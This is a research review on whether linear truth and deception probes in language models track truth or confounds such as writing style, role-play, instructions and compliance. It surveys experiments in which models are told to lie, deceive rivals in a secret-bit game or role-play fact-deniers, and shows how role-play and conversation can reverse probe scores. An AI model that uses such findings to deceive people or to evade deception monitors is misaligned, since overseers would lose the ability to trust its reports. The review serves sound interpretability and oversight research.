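The signal was weaker across many authors. In *Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2016), the same researchers matched 253 papers retracted for fraud with 253 unretracted papers from the same journals. The fraudulent papers scored higher on an index of obscure writing, with an effect size of about 0.44. A classifier using the index's components classified 57.2% of the papers correctly. It flagged 60.5% of the fraudulent papers but also 46% of the others, so being flagged multiplied the odds of fraud by only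 about 1.3. The test may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because it left out one paper at a time and other papers by the same author could remain in the training data.

The fraudulent papers contained more jargon than the genuine ones and averaged 3.5 more references, which made them look slightly more scholarly. Przybyła's fake-news sites, by contrast, stood out for their emotional language. A model that had learned to associate formal, technical prose with truth would tend to rank the fraudulent papers above the genuine ones.

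### When the same writer produces truth and falsehood

Except in Stapel's case, the true and false texts in these studies mostly came from different writers, but a language model can produce both. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used Grover, a model trained on news, to answer questions about CNN articles. Human annotators then labelled each answer true or false. The classifier was also Grover, trained further on the task, with a linear layer applied to the activation at the last token.

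The classifier told true from false answers 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always giving the more common label. Part of this came from length, which alone gave 56% accuracy. On short answers, the classifier was right only 62% of the time. In another test, the researchers reversed two statements in New York Times articles by adding and removing words such as "not". The classifier then did barely better than chance, at 53%.

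Yet the same kind of classifier was 95% accurate at detecting whether an article ended with a single machine-written sentence. It could identify the writer from very little text but mostly couldn't detect whether the writer was right. People also had trouble with this, as a volunteer working from the text alone had an F1 score of 0.68, and another who could look things up scored 0.84.

This classifier resembles a truth probe, except that its training also changed the model. Grover, a 2019 model, may have stored too few facts to check the answers, so its failure doesn't show that a larger model lacks a representation of truth. The failure does suggest that true and false statements differ little in style when they have the same author.

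Language models can also disguise the style of a human source. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* describes earlier work in which rewriting fake stories in the style of reputable outlets lowered detectors' F1 scores by up to 38%. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to judge whether news articles were true after rewriting that changed their style but not their facts. Under the strongest rewriting, the models did worse than random guessing, which shows that they rely on style when judging truth, but their confidence stayed just as high.

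Language models make rewriting easy, which should weaken any link between polish and accuracy in newer web text, although none of these studies measured how much false text on the web language models have rewritten. The link could even reverse. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) also cites evidence that detectors flag machine-written fake news more readily than human-written fake news, and mistake real news for fake after a language model has paraphrased it. Machine-written falsehoods are still hard to catch, though. In *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2024), people and language models each identified only about 60% of them.

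### Rough prose and training filters

A model might also associate falsehood with clumsy or badly spelled text. How much of that text it sees depends on the filters developers use to select training data. The GPT-3 filter that *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* rebuilt barely distinguishes reliable news outlets from unreliable ones. The study's p-value and sample size imply that the share of articles scoring above any given cutoff differed by only about 2 percentage points between the two groups, so the AUROC is at most about 0.52.

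The filter's scores depended strongly on topic. Among opinion pieces in school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after adjusting for length and pronouns. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. On essays from an English language exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question.

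This filter removes a lot of informal writing, accurate or not, from a model's training data and keeps many polished articles from unreliable outlets. Rough prose is therefore probably a poor guide to falsehood in the filtered data, though Przybyła's classifiers could still use differences that the filter misses. Other developers use different filters, so this may not hold for their models.

### Do models use signs of credibility?

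A link between style and reliability in web text matters for truth probes only if models learn it. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each model was given two real web passages with opposite answers and had to choose between them. Adding scientific references to a passage or making it sound more objective didn't make models more likely to choose its answer, and sometimes made them less likely to. Adding a line to say that the passage was about the question made them considerably more likely to choose its answer.

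That seems to conflict with Singh and colleagues' results, but they asked whether an article was true. Wan and colleagues instead told the models to answer only from the passages, which makes relevance important.

Newer models do respond to signs of rigour. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. A source that described a sensible method had much more influence than one that gave only its estimate. Adding valid statistics increased its influence further, and impossible statistics had about 74% as much effect as valid ones. For example, one source reported a retention rate of 75% from a sample of 2,400, with a confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, when the correct width is about 3.5 points. Opus 4.5 always spotted this error when it reviewed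 the claim on its own.

Jargon from the wrong field gave a source almost no influence, so technical vocabulary alone was not enough to sway the models. Warnings about bad statistics made some models rely less on the source, even when its statistics were valid. A checklist naming the exact errors to look for reduced Opus 4.5's reliance on the source by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.18 when they were valid, on a scale where 1 means adopting the source's estimate.

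Pradhan and Goley also trained probes on two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. A probe trained to separate sound methods from misplaced jargon in one field also worked in others, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.92. A probe for whether the statistics were possible scored only 0.52 and 0.56 across fields, although the models' activations contained that information when a claim was presented by itself. This is close to what critics of truth probes fear, which is that models have a general direction for how credible a source sounds but none for whether its numbers make sense. But a suitable method is also a good reason to trust a source, so the first probe wasn't detecting style alone.

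Models also respond to a claim's source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open-weight models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference.

A model may be able to identify the more reliable source without using that information in its answers. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models the past accuracy of two conflicting sources, then swapped the sources' records. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the more reliable source at least 99% of the time. Swapping the records changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points and Qwen's by none. A model's answers therefore don't reliably show what information it has about a source, and a probe might detect that information even in a model that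 doesn't use it.

### How much style is left in one sentence?

Truth probes often read single sentences, while the studies of outlets used whole articles. Przybyła's 81% accuracy on new outlets corresponds to d = 1.76 for a whole document, or an AUROC of 0.89, if the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. The documents averaged about 1,100 tokens, or perhaps 45 sentences. If each sentence contributed equally and independently, one sentence would have

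d = 1.76 / √45 = 0.26

which gives an AUROC of 0.57. This is probably an underestimate, because sentences in the same article repeat the same habits, so one sentence carries more of the total than the formula assumes. Some sentences, like the octopus headline, also give away far more than others.

Even if style perfectly identified the outlet, the outlet would be an imperfect guide to whether a claim is true. In Potthast and colleagues' collection, 61% of hyperpartisan outlets' articles with factual content were mostly true.

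Style probably signals falsehood most strongly in political news, where hyperpartisan outlets share a style and publish many more false stories than mainstream ones. The signal may also be fairly strong in economic and health news, though the evidence comes from few outlets. It is probably weaker in science and sport. For facts such as the locations of cities, there is no obvious group of unreliable writers with a style of their own. TruthfulQA covers a mixture of subjects. Its questions about conspiracies and health overlap with what fake-news sites write about, but it also includes the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the people who repeat that probably have no particular style in common.

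## Do truth probes survive a change of style?

Style carries some information about reliability, at least in political news, so a probe could be using it. The most direct test is to reword claims without changing their meaning and see whether the probe still separates true ones from false ones. Several groups have done this. Their results range from a small drop in score to chance performance, and the drops don't all have the same cause.

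### What a drop in score can mean

The toy case shows that a probe can have a perfect AUROC and still classify statements no better than chance. Its probe gives a statement the score t + 4s, where t is truth and s is style. Suppose someone rewrites the whole test set as tabloid headlines, so that s is always −1. True statements then score −3 and false ones −5. Every true statement still ranks above every false one, so the AUROC is 1. But all the scores are negative, so the probe labels every statement false and is right half the time.

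This probe scores an encyclopedic falsehood higher than a tabloid truth, even though its AUROC is perfect within each style. An AUROC measured within one style can't detect a shift that the style adds equally to every score. If that AUROC falls, either the probe was relying on something in the original wording or the model no longer recognises the fact. The table shows how to distinguish these two causes from a shifted cutoff.

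| Cause of the drop | The model's own answers | AUROC within the new style | What restores the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe relied on the old wording | Stay as accurate | Falls | Retraining the probe on varied styles |
| The model no longer recognises the fact | Become less accurate | Falls | Retraining doesn't help much |
| The cutoff no longer fits | Stay as accurate | Stays the same, while accuracy at the old cutoff falls | A new cutoff |

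More than one of these can happen at once. If retraining restores a probe's accuracy, the new probe might just be using cues specific to the new style. The recovery is more convincing if a probe trained on several styles also works on styles that were not in its training data.

### Typos, inverted sentences and translations

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the models' truth representations are fragile, and not just the probes. They altered true and false statements and trained new probes on each altered version, so a drop in performance couldn't come from training a probe only on the original wording. They used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, including TruthfulQA and a set of simple factual statements.

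They added up to five typos to each statement, inserted stray punctuation as often as every five characters, and rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They also translated the statements into French and Spanish, and negated them. To measure how unfamiliar each version was to a model, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For one model with public training data, statements with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases that were rarer in that data (correlation of −0.69).

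On the simple statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. AUROC also fell on the other three datasets. When Haller and colleagues asked the model whether each statement was correct, its answers became less accurate too. This points to the second cause in the table, that the model had trouble recognising the facts. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so it wasn't limited to facts the model had barely learned.

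Much milder rewording can have a similar effect on answers. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) compares paraphrases that led a model to answer a factual question wrongly with harmless paraphrases. The harmful ones had slightly more complex syntax but weren't clearly longer or shorter.

Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain Haller and colleagues' results. Translation hardly raised perplexity but hurt the probes more than the other changes did. Negation had no effect on the retrained probes, which suggests the earlier failures on negated sentences came from the probes' training rather than the models.

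They also report that the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, was the most fragile. On the simple statements, its AUROC fell more than three times as steeply with perplexity as the 8-billion-parameter version's. But a larger model probably has lower perplexity on all the versions, over a narrower range, so the same total drop in AUROC would look steeper. The Gemma 3 models seemed the most robust, though some of their linear probes had a slope of exactly 0.00 with no error, as a probe stuck at chance would.

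The researchers also picked the best layer for the original text and kept it for the altered text, so they would have missed information about truth that had moved to another layer. The alterations are also very different from ordinary variation in style. For example, a stray symbol in the middle of "Bhopal" may prevent the model from recognizing the name. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that natural rewording would be more realistic, but say it is hard to automate without changing the meaning.

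### Paraphrased questions and answers

Two studies that reworded TruthfulQA got opposite results. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on Qwen2-7B's activations for the original answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, 7.2% lower than before. However, the rewording only added an opening such as "To be precise" or "Simply put", so the probe could still use any cues in the original wording, including the negations that Namjoo and colleagues found.

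Rewording did far more damage in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned five models on incorrect answers and found a direction meant to capture honesty. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on 106 paraphrased ones. Swapping a few words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating a question into another language and back. If an unfamiliar style were the problem, we would expect bigger changes to do more harm. The near-perfect score more likely depended on something specific to the original questions.

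### Lying like a pirate

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested related probes, meant to detect deception rather than falsehood, on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or with false answers. A logistic regression probe used the activation at the last token of the response to predict which instruction the model had received.

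Kumar then repeated the test in eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. The table gives the average AUROC for two of the models.

| Probe's training data | Test data | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral style | Neutral style | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Neutral style | Eight new styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral and four other styles | The same four styles | 0.997 | 1.000 |
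| Neutral and four other styles | Four unseen styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

On the larger model, the original probe did no better than chance in the new styles. Training on only four extra styles restored almost all of its accuracy, even in styles not included in training. The activations therefore still contained information about truth, but the original probe used the wrong direction to read it. This is the clearest example of the first cause in the table of causes. It also suggests that the 27-billion-parameter model's poor result came from narrow training data rather than its size.

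*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* offers a possible explanation. The directions that a deception probe weights most heavily seem to encode surface features of its training source, while other directions carry over to new settings. The researchers had a language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each direction, then pick the directions that seemed to represent deception more generally. Probes restricted to those directions closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one using an ideal choice of directions on a test about insider trading, but only 25% on a test about deliberate underperformance.

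However, Kumar's probes were probably detecting the instruction to lie rather than false answers. The models sometimes answered correctly even when told to lie, so between 29% and 41% of the responses labelled deceptive may not have been lies. If all of these responses were true, along with all of the honest ones, a perfect detector of false answers could not tell them apart, and its AUROC would be between 0.80 and 0.86. Kumar's probes reached at least 0.998. An instruction to lie may be easier to detect in pirate speech than whether an answer is true.

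Kumar also argues that deception has no single direction, because the direction in which the activations varied most gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. This result shows only that deception isn't the main source of variation in the activations. A logistic regression probe also uses a single direction, and it was almost perfect on neutral text. The failure of probes on other kinds of deception is stronger evidence for Kumar's claim.

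### The text before a statement

A probe's score for a statement can change even when the statement stays the same. Schouten and colleagues put other sentences before a claim and measured how much the score changed. For instance, they told the model that New York is in the northern hemisphere, then asked whether the city's shortest period of daylight falls in December or June. They then replaced that premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters, neither of which should affect the answer.

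A logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B was trained on questions without premises. On average, random characters moved its score 1.04 times as far as a relevant premise did, and an unrelated sentence moved it 0.90 times as far. When the training questions included premises, these ratios fell to 0.52 and 0.58. As in Kumar's experiment, more varied training text made the probe less sensitive to irrelevant changes, but here much of the sensitivity remained.

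Some sensitivity to context is reasonable, since a relevant premise should change how likely a conclusion is. To test whether the truth direction contributes to this sensitivity, Schouten and colleagues shifted a premise's activations toward false. The probability the probe assigned to a conclusion that followed from the premise fell by up to about 10 percentage points. So a tabloid article full of absurd claims might lower a true headline's score because of the claims' content, regardless of their style.

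The position of a claim also affects how well probes transfer. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier. Adding the same closing phrase to every conversation improved transfer to the longer ones considerably. This may be because a probe that reads the last token is affected by whatever text comes last, and the fixed phrase makes that text the same in every conversation.

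### Medical questions in four registers

The most careful test of natural styles is *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026). It used 500 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in the style of a textbook, a patient, a doctor's note and a casual internet user. Every prompt ended by asking whether the answer was medically correct, and the probe read the last token of that question.

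They trained probes on 400 of the questions and tested them on the other 100, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC for each register. The last two columns give the results when the training text was in the same register as the test text, or in an equal mix of all four registers.

| Register | Example | Trained on textbook style | Trained on the same register | Trained on all four |
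|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?" | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.763 |
| Patient | "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it?" | 0.728 | 0.790 | 0.767 |
| Clinical note | "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" | 0.631 | 0.684 | 0.663 |
| Colloquial | "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" | 0.696 | 0.730 | 0.725 |

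The textbook-trained probes lost accuracy in every other register but stayed well above chance. For patients' language, a probe trained on that register did as well as the textbook probe did on textbook prose, so the drop came from the probe. Training on clinical notes recovered only about a third of the drop in that register, and the rest probably reflects the model's difficulty with the shorthand. The AUROC of the models' own yes-or-no judgments also fell outside the textbook register, by an average of 0.063, compared with 0.095 for the probes. With only 100 test questions, differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

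The results don't depend entirely on Sonnet's imitation of patients' writing. Mishra and colleagues also tested the textbook-trained probes on 84 real questions from Reddit, paired with correct and incorrect claims based on doctors' replies. The AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, similar to the scores on Sonnet's informal versions. It was only 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller Gemma models.

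Changing the medical specialty lowered the AUROC by only 0.03 on average. Changing the source of the questions lowered it most, by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. Rewriting the MedMCQA questions to look like MedQA's, while leaving the answers unchanged, made no difference. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from how exam writers construct wrong answers.

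But some of this drop may be due to style. Sonnet tended to make correct answers longer than incorrect ones, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on its rewritten text, compared with 0.52 on MedMCQA. Mishra and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their comparisons because they built all the inputs the same way, but the comparison between sources sets rewritten MedQA answers against original MedMCQA answers. When Sonnet rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions and their answers, the probes' AUROC was 0.727, close to their score on MedQA. When the researchers trained and tested probes on MedQA's original answers, the AUROC was only 0.653, so moving to a new source may lower the AUROC by much less than 0.21 when neither dataset contains Sonnet's wording.

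### Do reliable-sounding styles get higher scores?

A probe that fails on typos or pirate speech may be tracking the style of unreliable writers, or it may just generalize poorly to unfamiliar text. A probe that tracks that style should give lower scores to text written in it, whether the claims are true or false. The AUROC within each register can't show this, but accuracy at a fixed cutoff can help.

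Mishra and colleagues report each probe's accuracy and F1 score at a cutoff of 0.5. Each register has 200 test answers, 100 of which are correct, so the two scores are enough to calculate how many the probe called correct.

| Model | Textbook | Patient | Clinical note | Colloquial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 92 | 144 | 57 | 29 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 93 | 116 | 15 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | 93 | 158 | 63 |
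| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 73 | 149 | 64 |

All four probes classified far too few of the colloquial answers as correct. They were trained only on textbook prose, so their training data never paired slang with wrong answers. We would expect this result if the models represent casual internet writing as less trustworthy. The Llama probe also ranks the registers roughly by expertise, with doctors' notes and textbooks above writing by patients and internet users.

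The two Gemma probes don't fit this explanation. They classified more answers as correct in patients' language than in textbook prose, and very few in clinical notes, which sound like a doctor wrote them. Some of the variation may also come from the choice of layer, because the researchers picked the best layer separately for each register. The colloquial result is the best sign in these studies that a probe gives lower scores to a style that sounds unreliable, but the scores for the other registers could reflect unfamiliar wording as easily as how reliable the writer seems.

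## What do probes follow when truth conflicts with role, instruction or likelihood?

Researchers learn more about what a probe tracks by making truth conflict with another signal than by changing the style of the text. A change of style can make a probe less accurate without showing what it tracked instead of truth, but when two signals conflict, the probe's output can match only one of them. Researchers have tested truth against the role a model is playing, the instructions it has received and the answer it is most likely to give. In many of these tests, well-known probes rank false answers above true ones.

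### Fifteen characters who deny facts

Von Klinski and colleagues made truth conflict with role by having three models play 15 characters who reject established facts. Five are present-day types, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five are fictional, such as a British wizard, and five hold views that science has abandoned, such as an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth.

Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions in one short sentence, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 answers. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and clearly contradicted that answer in character. For example, the assistant said expert consensus confirmed the 1969 Moon landing, while the conspiracy theorist said the government had obviously faked it.

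The researchers tested eight earlier probes on these answers, one of them in two versions. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. A probe could get a perfect score from the prompt alone, because every true answer came after the assistant prompt and every false one came after a character prompt. The second test kept the wording of the answers but put both the true and the false one after the character's prompt, as if the model had written both in character.

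The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The probes are named after the researchers whose methods they copy, and "RepE" stands for representation engineering.

| Probe | What differed between its two training classes | Original prompts | Character's prompt for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger truth | Truth of plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| Marks/Bürger lie | Truth of the same statements, given as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 |
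| Cundy DolusChat | Truthful or dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Zou RepE | Instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Goldowsky-Dill role-play | Characters who tell the truth or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Cooney "Did you lie?" | Instruction to be honest or deceptive, then a question about lying | 0.901 | 0.328 |
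| MacDiarmid contrast pair | "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| Goldowsky-Dill self-description | "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 |

The "Did you lie?" probe fell furthest. Inserting an answer the model wouldn't have given in that context can't fully explain the drop, because the same probe scored 0.991 when the researchers put both answers after the assistant prompt instead.

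The training data explain some of the differences. Both RepE probes learned only from true statements, each after an instruction to be honest or to lie. The labels depended on the instruction, so these probes never had to distinguish true statements from false ones. DolusChat and the Marks/Bürger lie probe learned from true and false replies to the same prompt, and their scores barely changed in the second test.

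But the pattern isn't reliable. Zou RepE held up fairly well on Llama but fell from 0.982 to 0.201 on Gemma 3. The Marks/Bürger lie probe scored only 0.215 on Gemma 4 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

When a prompt gives the model a character to play, a true answer conflicts with what the model would probably say, what the character believes and what the prompt asks for. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore built a separate test for each conflict.

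The likelihood test used a quiz that awards points for false answers. After many rounds of mostly false answers, the model gave the false answer to the next question a higher probability than the true one in every pair.

The prompt for persona belief describes someone, such as Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. It allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, so the true answer contradicts her belief without breaking an instruction.

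In the compliance case, the prompt might require the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The probe then compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Other prompts require parentheses, so bracket type alone doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
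|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger truth | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger lie | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Cundy DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Zou RepE | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill role-play | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Cooney "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| MacDiarmid contrast pair | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill self-description | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

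Every probe scored below chance on compliance except the self-description probe, which scored 0.956. That score is hardly a success, because the same probe ranked false answers above true ones on the original persona answers.

A probe can score near 0 and still respond to truth because, as in the toy case, the stronger of two opposed signals decides the ranking, even if it is only slightly stronger. The results show that compliance outweighs truth in these probes, but not by how much.

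The failure was less general on the Gemma models. With Gemma 3, DolusChat scored 0.989 on compliance, and with Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.990.

Von Klinski and colleagues argue that these confounds at least partly explain why probes fail after a character's prompt, but the confounds and the failures match only loosely. On Llama, DolusChat had the lowest compliance score but the highest score of any earlier probe when both answers followed the character's prompt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 with the character's prompt. The researchers conclude that there are probably more confounds to find. A model may also treat using the wrong brackets quite differently from stepping out of character.

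### Training on answers that disobey

Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on data in which obedience and truth sometimes conflict. Two thirds of the data are plain statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, along with their negations. In the remaining third, obeying the instruction always gives a wrong answer. For example, a prompt might tell the model to answer "No" to everything and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both "Yes" and "No" as replies, labelled by whether they are correct. The models gave the obedient reply more than 99% of the probability.

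The toy case suggests why this could be enough. If a third of the examples break the pattern, a probe built from the difference of class means still gives the confound a third of its original weight. Logistic regression, which these researchers used, can reduce that weight to zero.

The new probe scored 1.000 on all three confound tests for Llama, partly because the researchers chose the training data to break the link between truth and compliance. Its AUROC of 0.976 with the character's prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. The Marks/Bürger lie probe, which has similar training data without the disobedient answers, scored 0.885.

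On the Gemma models, the new probe scored 0.900 and 0.988 with the character's prompt. It did worst on fictional characters, scoring 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3 for the British wizard. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on real facts also respond to facts about fiction, so a probe may make errors on a wizard's claims about magical creatures because those claims are true in the wizard's world.

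### Longer conversations can still reverse a probe

All of these tests use a single question and answer. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested conversations with several turns, mainly using Gemma 3 27B. They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. A probe trained on ordinary questions soon ranked false answers above true ones.

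They then trained a probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, much as von Klinski and colleagues trained on disobedient answers. This probe still reversed during a role-play in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Scores reversed for questions related to the conversation but changed little for basic science questions. The answers were just "Yes" or "No", so they had no prose style that could have changed.

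The same thing happened in a conversation about whether the model was conscious, although the correct answers to that question are more open to dispute. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides, the probe's scores alternated as the role changed. Science-fiction stories had much weaker effects, which suggests that playing a role matters more than reading about one. The reversals were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

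Probe scores may shift even without role-play. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and tracked the probe's scores after the user replied. The scores moved with the answer the model kept.

### Do role-playing models believe what they say?

If a model represents a character's claims as true, a probe that classifies them as true is working correctly. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether models do this with 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. They compared false claims that the persona would have believed with false claims it would have rejected. In one example, Darwin would have accepted that light travels through a "luminiferous aether", but not that the Sun orbits the Earth.

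They trained truth probes on plain factual statements and set the scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. The table shows how much different kinds of training changed the scores of false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, and how often the model stood by such a claim when a user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

| Training | Claims tested | Change in probe score | Claims defended |
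|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | The persona's false beliefs | +0.05 | 14% |
| Longer character training | The persona's false beliefs | +0.124 | 62% |
| Narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice | Denial or endorsement of historical atrocities, for the probe score; a wider range of false claims, for the defence rate | +0.28 | 56% |

The last row shows emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data causes harmful behavior well beyond the subject of that data. This training changed the probe's scores far more than ordinary character training did, although both made the model repeat falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play mainly changes a model's output, whereas some other training also changes what the model represents as true.

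Even a prompt had some effect. It lowered the scores of false claims, but for all 15 personas the drop was smaller for claims the persona would have believed than for claims it would have rejected.

The persona's false beliefs scored 0.43 after the short training, which had raised their scores by only 0.05. They must therefore have started at about 0.38, well above the average for false statements. The probe apparently scores once-respectable scientific claims as partly true even before any role-play. This fits the researchers' warning that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

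These results seem to conflict with the failures that von Klinski and colleagues found, but the probes differed. Sturgeon and colleagues used probes trained on statements, and the comparable Marks/Bürger lie probe also performed well on Llama. The Marks/Bürger truth probe did badly, perhaps because of chat formatting. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain text worked on chat-formatted statements at layer 56 of the same Llama model (AUROC 0.92) but performed at chance at layers 24 to 30. Von Klinski and colleagues read their truth probe at layer 18, and moving it to the token that marks the end of the reply raised its AUROC from 0.628 to 0.900.

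Another difference is that von Klinski and colleagues tested sentences the models had written, while Sturgeon and colleagues mostly presented statements as if a user had written them. When Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the model's turn instead, their results didn't change much.

### When two labels always agree

A probe can reverse even if all its training labels are correct. In Jayabahu's game, for example, a model is supposed to tell allies a secret bit and tell rivals the opposite. With an ally, the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give, so training a probe to detect either is exactly the same calculation.

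With a rival, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1. The ally-trained probe's AUROC of 0.006 for truth is therefore equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

The formula that explained failures on negated sentences also applies here if g is the direction for the secret bit and h is the direction for the prescribed answer. A difference-of-means probe trained on allies therefore reverses if h is longer than g. This is more likely in late layers, where the model is about to produce its answer. In the models whose probes reversed, the ally-trained probe still identified the bit perfectly at some earlier layers.

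A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000, so the activations must contain the bit itself, or something equivalent to it, as well as the role and the prescribed answer. If the role and the answer are each coded as +1 or −1, the bit is their product, which is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. No linear combination of the two can separate those cases.

The larger training set and the fact that the prompt states the bit both limit this result. Mixed training also needs labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which developers won't have for a model they haven't yet caught doing so.

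In another experiment, Jayabahu made the model work out the bit instead of reading it in the prompt. For example, the prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. On Gemma-2-9B, a mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but for the computed bit it stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. In a repeat of this experiment, however, the model deceived only 54.5% of rivals, so the repeat doesn't reproduce the case of a model that always deceives them.

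Ambiguous labels also don't always lead to a reversal. Two models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials.

Training a new probe for each condition can exaggerate the effect of the condition. Across 14 versions of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained anew for each one had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, trained on another version and left unchanged, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000.

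### "Quirky" models and a speaker called Bob

Jayabahu's model changes its answer for different listeners, whereas Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) varied the speaker in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Using eight base models and 12 datasets, they trained 96 quirky models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt and to answer correctly when the name was "Alice". Bob's errors follow simple rules, such as that the largest city in a region is always its capital.

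In the main experiments, only the name marked a speaker as unreliable, not the prose style. A probe trained on Alice's prompts could track either truth or the model's output, because the two agree there. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts shows which it tracks, because there the two can differ. A probe that tracked only the speaker's reliability would give all of Bob's claims the same score and do no better than chance.

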